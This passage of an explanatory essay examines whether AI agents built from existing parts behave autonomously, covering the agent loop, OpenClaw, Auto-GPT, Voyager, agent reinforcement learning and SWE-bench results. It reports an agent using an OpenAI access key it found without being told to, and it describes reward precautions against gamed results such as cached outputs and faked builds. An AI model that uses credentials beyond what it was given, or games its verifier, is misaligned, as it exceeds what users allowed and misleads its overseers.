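# Whether composing existing components can yield autonomous AI agent behaviour

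## How a language model is turned into an agent

In the software industry, "AI agent" now usually means a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model, carrying out the actions specified in the model's output, and feeding the results back to the model. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. A programmer types a request, and the agent searches the files, edits them, runs the tests and reports back, sometimes after hundreds of actions.

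Almost all the parts of a language-model agent existed before anyone built one, including language models, search engines, command lines, text files and program loops. "Composition" here means building an agent by joining such parts without inventing new ones. The question is whether composition can produce autonomous behaviour, where "autonomous" means, for now, that a system completes a task without a person steering it. People who build and study these systems give very different answers, partly because the question combines several others. Separating these questions requires some knowledge of what each part does.

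### The model alone

A language model takes in text and returns text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as whole numbers. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes how probable each possible next token is. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the output is complete. *How coding agents work*, by the programmer Simon Willison, gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which the model will almost certainly continue with "mat". Given the opening of a sentence about a Python function that downloads a file, the model continues with the code.

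A language model retains nothing between calls. A chatbot can refer back to what a user typed ten minutes ago because the chat program stores the conversation and sends all of it again with every new message. Anthropic tells developers who use its models to do the same. The model also takes no actions itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The model computes only when another program calls it.

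Even a plain chatbot is more than a model. The software around the model is called the harness, or by some writers the scaffold. It assembles the model's input, interprets its output and interacts with the outside world. Anthropic makes this distinction for its own product: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." An agent is a model together with a harness, acting on some environment. In everyday speech, people often don't separate the model from the harness. Wright (2026) points out in *Your Agent Is Not the Model* that the same model behaves differently in different harnesses, so a complaint about "the model" is often a complaint about the software around it.

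### Tool calls and the loop

In a chat, when the model suggests a command, the user runs it and pastes the output back. With tool calls, the harness does this instead. It first adds a description of the available tools to the model's input. The model can then output a request in an agreed format, with the tool's name and arguments. In Willison's example, the model is asked about the weather in San Francisco and outputs `get_weather("San Francisco")`. The harness finds this string, runs the function, adds the result ("61°, Partly cloudy") to the conversation and calls the model again.

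The harness can check the model's request before running anything. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists typical checks: whether the tool exists, the arguments are valid, a file path lies inside the permitted folder, and the user must approve. If the harness refuses the request, it sends the refusal back to the model as text in place of a result.

One tool call thus takes two calls to the model. The agent loop leaves the number open:

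```
context = instructions + tool_descriptions + request
repeat at most LIMIT times:
    output = model(context)
    context = context + output
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output
    for each call in output:
        result = execute(call)
        context = context + result
return "stopped: limit reached"
```

The context is all the text the model receives in one call. The run ends when the model's output contains no tool call, or when the run reaches the developer's limit, if there is one. Willison thinks a simple version takes a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes much more work.

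The loop lets the model's output determine the next step after each result. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls such systems agents and distinguishes them from workflows, in which a programmer has written the path in advance. A program that always drafts an advertisement and then translates it is a workflow, however good the model is. Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

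### A failing test, step by step

Suppose a programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file that handles logins. The following run is based on a trace in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, with invented code and one deliberate mistake added.

The harness gives the model three tools: `shell`, `read_file` and `edit_file`. The model's first output is `shell("cd src && npm test")`, which runs the tests in the `src` folder. The harness executes the command and appends the output: `3 failed. isExpired: expected true, received false`.

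The second output is `read_file("src/auth.ts")`. The agent is already inside `src`, so the harness appends `Error: no such file: src/src/auth.ts` to the text from which the model computes its next output. The harness does not diagnose the mistake, but that text also contains the earlier `cd src`. The third output is `read_file("/app/src/auth.ts")`, with the full path, and the harness appends the contents of the file, including the line `return token.expiresAt > now`.

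That comparison is backwards. The fourth output is `edit_file("/app/src/auth.ts", "expiresAt > now", "expiresAt <= now")`, and the harness appends `1 line changed`. The fifth is `shell("npm test")`, which returns `3 passed`. The sixth contains no tool call, only the sentence "I corrected the expiry check in auth.ts, and all three tests pass now", so the loop ends and the programmer has control again.

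Anthropic's engineers ran into this mistake while building an agent for SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. The model got relative file paths wrong once the agent had left the project's main folder. The engineers rewrote the tool to accept only full paths, and the errors stopped. The loop lets a later output repair such an error, and a better tool prevents it.

### Memory, plans, sub-agents and timers

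The model keeps nothing between calls, so by the sixth call its input must contain the instructions, the request, and all five earlier outputs and their results. If the first input has *p* tokens and each call adds *k*, the *n*th call sends *p* + (*n* − 1)*k* tokens, and all *n* calls together send *np* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2. With *p* = 5,000 and *k* = 1,000, a run of 100 calls ends with an input of 104,000 tokens and sends about 5.5 million in all. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's harness, acknowledges this quadratic growth and describes the remedy. Each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the service running the model can reuse its earlier computation, and the computation needed to run the model then grows only in proportion to the input's length.

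Reuse does not address the other limit, the model's context window, which is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, input and output together. When a run approaches this limit, the harness usually compacts the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version that leaves some content out. In Claude Code, the summary keeps the user's requests and important pieces of code, but detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. An instruction given at the start of a long run, such as to leave a certain folder alone, can be lost this way.

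Files are the more durable kind of memory. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads into the context a file of standing instructions that the user writes and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a file of notes that the agent has saved. Such agents remember largely by having text put back into their context, while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change.

A written plan needs even less software. Codex includes a tool called `update_plan` that adds a list of steps to the context, where it can influence later outputs. Calling the tool doesn't change anything in the project.

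A sub-agent is a second loop that the main agent starts with a tool call. It begins with a fresh context and returns only its final response. If it searches forty files, it adds one paragraph to the main agent's context instead of forty files, but the main agent then has only a summary, not the details. Raschka warns that developers must also limit sub-agents, for instance by letting them read files but not change them. Otherwise, several agents may duplicate work, edit the same file or start more sub-agents.

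In the examples so far, a person starts each run, but a timer or an event can do this instead. A scheduler can send the request every morning at six, and Claude Code can run inside the automatic pipelines that software teams use to test and release code. Agent platforms such as OpenClaw keep many long-lived agents running across chat channels. Even in these cases, the model runs only when another program calls it, and a person set up that program.

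### Where the parts came from

The alternation of reasoning and action in today's loops goes back largely to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. They described an agent in the standard way, as a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) that gives the probability of each action *a*ₜ in the context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where the *o*'s are observations. Then they enlarged the set of actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all pieces of language. An action from *L* is a "thought". It has no effect on the environment and brings no observation back, but it becomes part of the context for the next step. (The plan tool in Codex does much the same.)

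Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM-540B a few worked examples in its input, without training it for the task, and tested it on 134 games of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. When the examples included thoughts, the model solved 71% of the games with the best set of examples and 57% on average over six sets. With the thoughts removed, its best result was 45%. An older system trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task solved 37%. In a characteristic failure, the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

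The reason the thoughts helped is less clear than those figures suggest. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, and found that changes as slight as swapping in synonyms could disrupt it. This is a serious objection to ReAct as an explanation of the performance, but the format is still in use. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), a survey of systems that combine models with other components, describes agents as calling tools in a "ReAct-style loop".

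*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), the early landmark on tool calls, showed how to train a model to make them. The model first proposed places in ordinary text where a call to a calculator, a search engine or another tool might help. The researchers ran the calls and kept only those that helped the model predict the words that followed. Let *L*⁺ be the model's error in predicting those words when it has the call and its result, and *L*⁻ the smaller of its errors with no call and with the call but no result. The researchers kept a call if *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ was at least a set threshold. They then trained the model on the text with these calls included. In use, the software pauses the model when it reaches the point where a result should come, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue.

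Toolformer, which has 6.7 billion parameters, scored 40.4% on a set of arithmetic word problems, against 14.0% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size. With its tools switched off, it scored 14.8%. Access to tools was not enough by itself, though, because in a parallel test on smaller models, tools brought little benefit below about 775 million parameters. Schick and colleagues allowed Toolformer one tool call per input, and it could not pass one tool's output to another, so it called tools without running in a loop.

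Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built an earlier, more elaborate form of the memory that files now provide. In *Generative Agents*, they put 25 characters, all running on the model behind ChatGPT, into a simulated small town. Each had a "memory stream", a dated list of everything it had observed. Because the list outgrew the context window, the harness scored every entry and passed only the top ones to the model. The score was the sum of three numbers, each scaled from 0 to 1: recency, which decayed by a factor of 0.995 per hour of game time and so halved in about six days; importance, which the model had rated from 1 to 10; and relevance, or how close the entry's meaning was to the present situation. When the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the harness had the model draw general conclusions from them and added these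 "reflections" to the stream.

The researchers gave one character the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party and another a crush on a neighbour. Over two simulated days, the invitations spread and five characters turned up on time. The simulation's clock, not a user, triggered the individual actions. The experiment measured only how believable the characters were, and they became less believable when the researchers removed memory, reflection or planning.

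Park and colleagues acknowledge that their work descends from "cognitive architectures" such as Soar and ICARUS, which researchers had built for decades in a line that began with the computer scientist Allen Newell. These programs had short-term and long-term memories and ran in cycles of perceiving, planning and acting. Some played opponents in shooting games, and others flew aircraft in combat training simulations. Their cycle closely resembles the ten lines above, except that a language model now selects the action. The older systems selected it by matching the situation against procedures that people had written by hand, so the agent could do only what someone had written a procedure for.

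### Three claims and four views

Chen and colleagues write a composed system as *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*), where *L* is the set of language models, *C* the other components and *D* the design that connects them. They define such systems as addressing tasks beyond the reach of a model alone. That settles by definition part of what is in dispute, and leaves the rest untouched. It is better to have the claims separately:

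1. **Capability claim:** the assembled system does things that no part does alone.
2. **Reliability claim:** it does them dependably over long tasks.
3. **Autonomy claim:** it is autonomous in a sense in which earlier software was not.

The failing test is enough to establish a weak form of the capability claim, since a model alone cannot edit a file and a command line cannot work out which edit to make. A stronger form would add that the harness contributes competence as well as access. The example doesn't support this, because the model produced both the corrected path and the corrected line. One success in six calls is also almost no evidence for the reliability claim, which concerns how often the agent succeeds on tasks of a given length and can only be tested with repeated runs.

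The autonomy claim is harder to define precisely. Autonomy must involve more than working without a person's steering, since a thermostat does that, and so does a backup program that has run every night for ten years. It also requires choosing steps that nobody wrote down in advance, which neither of them does. It is debatable whether this ability amounts to a new kind of autonomy, and Park and colleagues state in a footnote that their characters' behaviour does "not imply genuine agency". A new kind of autonomy would also be separate from reliability. The backup program is reliable without it, and an agent could have it and still fail at most of its long tasks.

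Four views dominate the argument, and a person can consistently hold more than one. The first is that joining a capable model to a loop, tools, memory and a plan is enough to produce autonomous behaviour, without further invention. The second is that the ability lies in the trained model and the harness is a workspace. In the words of a University of Virginia course page, "The harness doesn't make Claude smart; Claude is already smart." The third is that composed agents are unreliable over long autonomous tasks, however well developers choose the parts, because errors accumulate from step to step. The fourth is that composed agents are capable, and perhaps dependable, but not autonomous in a new sense, because people still supply the goals and tools and prompt them to start.

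## The view that assembling known parts is enough

People who hold this view claim that assembling known parts is enough once a model is good at choosing actions and correcting its mistakes. Their best example is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that the programmer Peter Steinberger began in November 2025, largely alone and mostly from existing software.

### How Steinberger built OpenClaw

Steinberger had wanted an assistant of this kind since April 2025 but assumed that the AI companies would build one. In November he spent an hour connecting WhatsApp to Claude Code himself. He explains in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* (2026) that his program passed each incoming message to Claude Code on the command line and sent the response back to WhatsApp. The program relied on Claude Code for its agent loop. Willison (2026) traced the project's names through its version history, from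 "Warelay", a WhatsApp relay, on 24 November 2025 to "OpenClaw" on 30 January 2026.

Steinberger added support for images in a few more hours. Then, on a trip to Marrakesh, he absent-mindedly sent a voice message, which he had not built support for, and got an answer. He asked the agent how it had done this. By its account, the file had arrived without an extension, so it read the first bytes, identified the audio format and converted the file with ffmpeg, a standard media program. The speech-recognition program Whisper was not installed, so the agent used an OpenAI access key it found on the machine to send the recording to OpenAI's servers for transcription. It then answered his question about a restaurant.

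All the programs in this sequence already existed, but nobody had written the sequence. Unlike the nightly backup program, the system chose its own steps. This is one anecdote, told by the builder and based on the agent's own description, so it shows that such behaviour is possible but not how often it succeeds. The run also depended on a key that nobody had told the agent to use, which is a good reason to worry about giving an agent this much access.

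The later versions replaced Claude Code with a smaller loop. Ronacher (2026) explains in *Pi* that OpenClaw is built on Pi, a coding agent by Mario Zechner with only four tools, which read files, write files, edit files and run shell commands. The shell is the most important of the four. To extend the agent, Steinberger says, a developer installs another command-line program and adds a sentence telling the model that it exists. The model can read the program's help text when it needs the details. It can also chain programs, for instance to filter a long weather report so that only the temperature enters the context. Composition therefore happens twice in OpenClaw, when the developer assembles the harness and when the agent combines programs during a task.

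This loop sits inside the gateway, a single program that runs permanently on the user's computer or server. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the gateway holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage, using existing open-source libraries for some. A user can message the agent from a phone while it works on a computer at home.

Memory consists of text files. The harness loads one file of lasting facts and decisions at the start of a session, and the agent can search dated daily notes for details. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* also describes two measures against forgetting. Before the harness compacts a long conversation, it runs a silent extra turn that prompts the model to save anything important. A scheduled process called "dreaming" later moves selected material from the daily notes into the long-term file. The developers credit the *Generative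 Agents* research for part of this design, which plainly resembles the "reflections" of Park and colleagues.

The gateway also contains a scheduler. In the early design described in OpenClaw's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, a job can run once at a given time, at fixed intervals, or on a calendar pattern such as seven every morning. Outside events, such as an incoming email, can also start a run. A special case is the "heartbeat", which in Steinberger's first version sent the model the prompt "surprise me" every half hour. The later default prompt, given in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, told the model to read and follow a checklist. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a fixed acknowledgement, which the harness discarded, so the user saw nothing.

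Suppose a client emails at three in the morning asking to move a meeting. The gateway receives Google's notification and passes it to the model, along with a stored note that the user keeps Fridays free. The model outputs a shell command that reads the calendar, then a message proposing Thursday, which the gateway delivers to WhatsApp. An email program could have delivered the notification, and a chatbot could have suggested Thursday if someone had pasted in the email and the calendar. When the components are connected, no one has to transfer the information between them.

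### The same loop in 2023

Two programs with nearly the same design had become famous almost three years earlier. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released one of them, Auto-GPT, in March 2023. The user gave it a role and up to five goals. In each cycle the model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5, returned a thought, a plan, a criticism of that plan and one command, such as searching the web, writing a file or running a Python program. The harness ran the command and appended the result. The user had to approve each command unless "continuous mode" was on.

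BabyAGI, written by the investor Yohei Nakajima, was a simple loop around a language model. It kept a list of tasks serving one objective, sent the first task to the model and stored the answer. A second call to the model proposed new tasks based on that answer, a third put the list in order, and the cycle repeated. The original version had no tools, so it could only "carry out" a task by writing text about it, and it had no check outside the model on whether a task had failed or was already complete.

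Auto-GPT and BabyAGI attracted enormous interest, but users soon found that they rarely finished anything substantial. Auto-GPT would repeat searches, or break a goal into sub-goals and then break those down again, while the model bill grew. BabyAGI could keep producing tasks indefinitely. Yao and colleagues had already seen ReAct get stuck in similar loops.

### The threshold argument

One argument is that the way the agents of 2023 were assembled was sound all along, and started to work when the models passed some threshold of ability. Those agents and OpenClaw use almost the same loop, with similar kinds of tools and memory. The earlier agents mostly stalled, but OpenClaw often completes what its users ask, and the models improved greatly in between. Leonis Newsletter's *OpenClaw (aka Clawdbot) and the AI Threshold Effect* makes this argument explicitly, crediting above all Anthropic's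 Claude Opus 4.5 with planning, acting and recovering "without constant failure loops".

Steady improvement in models can produce a sudden change in agents. Suppose a task contains ten obstacles, such as a missing program or a wrong file path, and the agent gets past each one with probability *r*, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability *r*¹⁰, which is about 0.1% when *r* is 0.5, 35% when *r* is 0.9, and 82% when *r* is 0.98. Over that range the agent goes from seeming useless to seeming useful, although the model has only become steadily better at handling obstacles. The independence assumption is crude, but the argument depends only on the completion rate rising steeply with *r*.

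Steinberger wanted to convert part of an earlier project, VibeTunnel, into a more memory-efficient programming language, but all his automated attempts "failed miserably". Four or five months later, he typed a one-line request and left OpenAI's Codex running for about six hours. It got the conversion right except for one detail. The programmer and the project were the same, but the target language had changed from Rust to Zig. He also does not mention which models or harnesses the failed attempts used, so his experience is only suggestive evidence.

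The argument's weak point is its assumption that little besides the model had changed. Context windows had also grown, from 8,192 tokens in the standard version of GPT-4 in early 2023 to 200,000 in Opus 4.5. A run that starts at 5,000 tokens and adds 1,000 with each call, like the one in the last section's arithmetic, would outgrow the smaller window at the fifth call, while the larger one has room for nearly two hundred calls. The smaller window may explain some of the circling in Auto-GPT, because a model can propose the same failed search again once the record of it has dropped out of the context.

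Prices had also fallen, from $30 per million input tokens with GPT-4 to $5 with Opus 4.5, so the same budget covered far more attempts. In early 2023 OpenAI's interface had no built-in format for tool calls. Auto-GPT's instructions had to request one, with no guarantee that the model would comply. Developers have since trained models specifically to call tools. Steinberger also had months of his own command-line programs ready for the agent to use, and he gave it access to his files and accounts. Users also asked for different things. "Check whether I'm free on the night of this concert" is a much easier request than "build a profitable business", the kind of goal people often gave Auto-GPT.

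The timing makes these causes even harder to separate. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, the same day as the first entry in OpenClaw's version history, so nobody saw OpenClaw fail on an older model and then succeed on a newer one. The threshold argument compares different harnesses on different models. Only experiments that hold either the harness or the model fixed can show how much each contributed.

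OpenClaw's popularity doesn't establish that it works well either. Willison noted that it had 196,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, by mid-February 2026. By September, *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) was reporting that Chinese enthusiasm had faded. *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that visits to the project's GitHub page fell by nearly two thirds, from 28.8 million at the April peak to under 10 million. Some of the causes it lists have nothing to do with ability, such as competition and Anthropic's decision to stop people from running OpenClaw on their Claude subscriptions, which doubled their costs. But it also lists a shortfall in ability: early versions broke down when the context grew, so users had to explain their circumstances again every few days.

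### Voyager: a better assembly around the same model

One experiment shows that the threshold for autonomous behaviour cannot depend on the model alone. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, without further training, to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into increasingly advanced tools. The model received a text description of the game and acted by writing short programs that controlled the character.

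Voyager added three components to a plain loop. An automatic curriculum prompted GPT-4 to propose the next task based on the character's inventory and surroundings and on which tasks had succeeded or failed. A separate GPT-4 call checked whether the task was complete and, if not, suggested what to change. When a program passed this check, the harness saved it in a skill library, from which it retrieved the five most relevant programs for each new task. A program for making a wooden pickaxe could therefore become part of a later program for mining iron.

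Voyager obtained 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the best earlier method. When the researchers replaced the curriculum with a random choice of tasks, the number of items fell by 93%, because many tasks are impossible until the player has the right tools. When they removed the self-check, it fell by 73%. Without the skill library, the agent did well at first and then levelled off. It could still make iron tools but never diamond ones, which the full system made in one of three runs.

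Wang and colleagues also built a version of Auto-GPT for the game, again on GPT-4. It needed 92 rounds on average to make its first wooden tool, against 6 for Voyager. Both agents used the same model, so a better arrangement of parts explains why Voyager was competent and Auto-GPT stalled. Voyager's parts were ordinary: a list of tasks, a folder of programs and additional calls to the same model. This strongly supports the view that composition can be enough, though each version had only three runs, in a game with convenient control commands where mistakes do little harm.

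The experiment also supports the other half of the threshold argument. When GPT-3.5 wrote the programs instead of GPT-4, the agent obtained less than a fifth as many items. So a threshold, if there is one, depends on both the model and the harness. GPT-4 needed Voyager's elaborate harness to make steady progress in Minecraft, whereas OpenClaw runs on a loop with four tools. Better models seem to have made some of the harness unnecessary, although playing Minecraft and running errands are too different for the comparison to prove it.

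### Expressing the gain as training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for measuring how much additions of this kind improve a model. The "compute-equivalent gain" is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to reach the same benchmark score without the addition. If an addition raises a model's score from 30% to 40%, and reaching 40% by training alone would take five times the computation, the gain is 5.

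"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys improvements in tool use, prompting, scaffolding (programs that structure a model's work), selection among several answers, and further training on better data. Most raised performance on the relevant benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Any additional training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer can therefore get performance from an existing model that would otherwise have required a much larger one.

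One drawback of the measure for the present question is that it combines gains from the harness with gains from further training. Schick and colleagues made Toolformer from a model that took roughly a twentieth as much computation to train as GPT-3. Toolformer scored far higher than GPT-3 in arithmetic, which implies a gain of more than 20 on this measure. But with its tools switched off, Toolformer still scored about twice as high as the original model on one set of word problems, so the tools cannot have produced the whole gain.

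The other drawback is that compute-equivalent gain has no finite value for tasks that a model alone cannot do at all. No amount of training lets a model edit a file when nothing executes its output, so *S*(*C*) stays at zero however large *C* becomes. Compute-equivalent gain can measure how much better a composed system answers questions, but not the value of being able to act, which is most of what OpenClaw's parts provide.

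### The objection that nothing here is new

Many programmers were unimpressed by OpenClaw. Steinberger himself reports their complaint that the project is "all just glue of a few different dependencies" and contains nothing original. Some of the AI experts who spoke to TechCrunch in February 2026 said much the same. The complaint is accurate about the parts. Chat programs, coding agents, text files and schedulers were all familiar, and OpenClaw introduced no new method of training or reasoning.

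Steinberger replies that "sometimes just rearranging things and, like, adding a few new ideas" is all it takes, and he compares his critics to people who dismissed Dropbox as an old file-transfer program with extra steps. He is right to separate the question of whether the parts are new from the question of whether the behaviour is new. If old parts ruled out new behaviour, no program could do anything new, since every program consists of instructions that the processor already had. To show that OpenClaw's behaviour is old, a critic has to point to an earlier system that behaved the same way.

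One important case supports the critics. The agent that worked out how to handle a voice message was Claude Code, which Anthropic had been selling for months, and Steinberger's relay only delivered the file. This improvisation was new compared with Auto-GPT, but it did not come from OpenClaw. OpenClaw's main additions were access to more of the user's life, availability from any phone, and the ability to start work without waiting for a message.

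Admirers put most weight on the last of these. The United Nations University blog post *the lobster in the machine* describes the change from a chatbot that waits to an agent that "doesn't wait" as "a genuine paradigm shift". Steinberger is more modest and agrees that the heartbeat is "just a cron job in the end", cron being the standard Unix scheduler. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the developers of his project have since replaced the separate heartbeat feature with an ordinary scheduled job that the user can edit or delete.

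## The view that the ability lies in the trained model

When Claude Code worked out how to handle Steinberger's voice message, the harness provided little more than a command line, and the model's output determined each step. People who hold the second view think this is typical, and regard the harness as a thin wrapper that a developer could swap for another without losing much.

In 2023 this view was hard to defend, because the same model, GPT-4, stalled in Auto-GPT but made steady progress in Voyager. Since then, developers have begun running the agent loop during training and adjusting the model's weights according to how each run turns out. If this view is right, the trained model now does much of the planning, checking and recovery that programmers once wrote into the harness.

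### Training on whole runs

A model first learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Developers then use two methods to teach it to act. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce the actions in successful recorded runs. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own runs, and the training program makes the better ones more likely.

Let *y* be a complete run, with its observations *o*ₜ and actions *a*ₜ, and let *R*(*y*) be its reward, for example 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they don't. Training looks for weights *θ* that maximise

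*J*(*θ*) = E[*R*(*y*)],

the average reward over the runs that the model produces with those weights. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is simply the success rate. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The harness runs the same task several times. The runs differ because the software picks tokens partly at random.
2. A verifier, such as the project's test suite, scores each outcome.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each run's score.
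4. It changes the weights so that the model's own tokens become more probable in runs with a positive result and less probable in runs with a negative one.

The restriction to the model's own tokens follows from the mathematics. The probability of a run is a product over its steps:

P(*y*) = ∏ₜ P(*o*ₜ | earlier steps) · π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ; *θ*).

The first factor describes the environment, such as what a test program prints, and does not depend on the weights. When the training program takes the logarithm and differentiates with respect to *θ*, that factor disappears. For *K* runs, the weights therefore move in the direction

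(1/*K*) Σᵢ (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*) Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ᵢₜ | *c*ᵢₜ; *θ*),

where *R̄* is the group's average. Tool outputs stay in the context, where they influence the next action, but they are not in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForgeRL*, get this separation by placing a small program between the harness and the model. It records each input that the harness sends and each output that the model returns, and tool results occur only in the inputs.

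Suppose four runs on the failing test from the first section all reach the message `no such file`, and the model then has a 25% chance of outputting the full path and a 75% chance of repeating the wrong one. One run outputs the full path and fixes the bug, while the other three repeat the mistake until they hit the limit.

| Run | Output after the error | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
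| 1 | full path | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | wrong path again | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | wrong path again | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | wrong path again | 0 | −0.25 |

GRPO, a widely used version of the method, also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. The effect of the simpler, undivided scores can be calculated by writing the probability of the full path as 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) and assuming that training can change only *z*. The success contributes 0.75 × 0.75 and each failure 0.25 × 0.25, for an average of 0.1875. With a step size of 1, *z* rises by that amount, and the probability of the full path rises from 25% to about 29%. After thousands of such steps on many tasks, a model that recovered only occasionally can come to do so regularly.

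All four runs also contain the original mistake, the first use of the wrong path. The scores it receives across the runs add up to zero, so this round neither encourages nor discourages it. Training discourages the mistake only through groups in which some runs avoid it. For the same reason, a task has no effect on training if every run fails or every run succeeds.

### Making tasks to train on

Training of this kind needs many tasks, each with a way to score the result. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes how its developers produced such tasks. They collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had language models invent over 20,000 others, in fields from financial trading to robot control. They then created thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and selection of these tools, and generated tasks for each agent with a rubric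 listing what counts as success.

Language models played the users, and a simulator took the place of the tools. The simulator tracked the effects of earlier calls and sometimes returned failures. A judge model compared each run with its rubric, and the developers used only the successful runs for supervised fine-tuning of K2.

For reinforcement learning in software engineering, Moonshot collected bug reports and proposed changes from GitHub, along with tests that a computer could run, and built a system that could run more than 10,000 isolated test machines at once. For mathematics and logic, it chose only problems of moderate difficulty, since the model learns little from very easy or very hard ones. K2's training also subtracts the group's average reward, *r̄*, from each run's reward, *r*, but it limits how far the model moves in one round. For each run it minimises the square of *r* −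 *r̄* − *τ* log(*p*/*p*₀), where *p* and *p*₀ are the run's new and old probabilities and *τ* is a constant. With *τ* = 1, the target for the successful run above would be 2.1 times its old probability, and the target for each failed run would be 0.78 times. A larger *τ* brings both targets closer to the old probabilities.

Other developers have automated the invention of tasks further. The pipeline in *K2-Horizon* (2026) starts with only the name of a field, such as flight booking. It links two tools whenever one returns something the other requires. For example, a flight search returns the flight number needed to make a booking. Each task is a path through these links, so no task can require a tool that doesn't exist.

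The reward is the weak point, because training favours whatever the verifier accepts, whether or not the developer intended it. The programming writer codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, describes the precautions Moonshot took with a successor to K2. For tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics chips, the reward penalised tricks such as storing results for inputs seen before. Web projects received no reward if they failed to build or if the result was faked.

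K2's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, suggest that the loop helps some models far more than others. Moonshot tested several models both in a fixed workflow that produced one patch without running tests and as agents with a shell and an editor.

| Model | Fixed workflow | Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% | +14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% | +13.8 |
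| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.6% | 38.8% | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.4% | 34.4% | −5.0 |

Qwen3 did worse when it was free to choose its own steps. This fits the second view, although the four models differ in many ways besides their training as agents. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison using one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Reinforcement learning alone, on about 6,000 examples, raised its score from 41.8% to 56.4% on the same bugs.

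### From SWE-agent to mini-SWE-agent

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, who built the best-known harness for SWE-bench, have argued for both sides of this question. In *SWE-agent* (2024), they proposed that language models are a new kind of software user and need their own interface. The ordinary Linux shell served the models badly because it had no simple command for changing a few lines in a file and gave no warning when an edit broke the code.

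Their interface showed a file 100 lines at a time. A search listed up to 50 results, and if there were more, it returned only a suggestion to narrow the search. The edit command checked the syntax of each change and discarded invalid ones. To save context, the harness reduced every observation except the last five to a single line.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the full benchmark, while an agent with only the shell solved 11.0%. Details of the design had large effects. SWE-agent's rate fell to 12.7% when the viewer showed whole files. It was 15.7% with no special search tool, but 12.0% with one that presented results one by one, because the model tended to step through every match and use up its budget. On all 2,294 bugs in the full benchmark, SWE-agent solved 12.47%. The previous best, from a system without a loop, was 3.8%.

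The SWE-agent team later wrote mini-SWE-agent to see how an agent "100x simpler" would perform. Its core is about 100 lines of Python. Its only tool is the shell, so it has no dedicated file viewer or search command, and it appends each model output and command result to the context without shortening the history. It scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified. The team explains in the documentation that as models became more capable, much of the earlier tooling was "not needed at all to build a useful agent". The maintainers of SWE-bench now use mini-SWE-agent to compare models because it adds so little to them.

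The bugs, the models and the harness all changed between the 12.47% and 74% scores, so the difference does not isolate the effect of any one of them. A fairer starting point is the shell-only agent of 2024, which resembles mini-SWE-agent in design and scored 11.0%. Mini-SWE-agent scored more than 60 points higher than that agent, while the special interface added 7 points in 2024. Even allowing for the different selections of bugs, most of the improvement must have come from the models.

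It is uncertain how much of this was improvement in ability, because SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value as a test. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, calls it "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), meaning that models have been trained on its problems or their solutions. The research group Epoch AI marks it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Some of the 74% may therefore be recall, which would also be in the weights but isn't the ability in dispute. However, a newer test, DeepSWE, also suggests that the ability lies in the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on it in the company's own harness and 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent, according to the company's product site, Kimi (2026).

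### The bitter lesson

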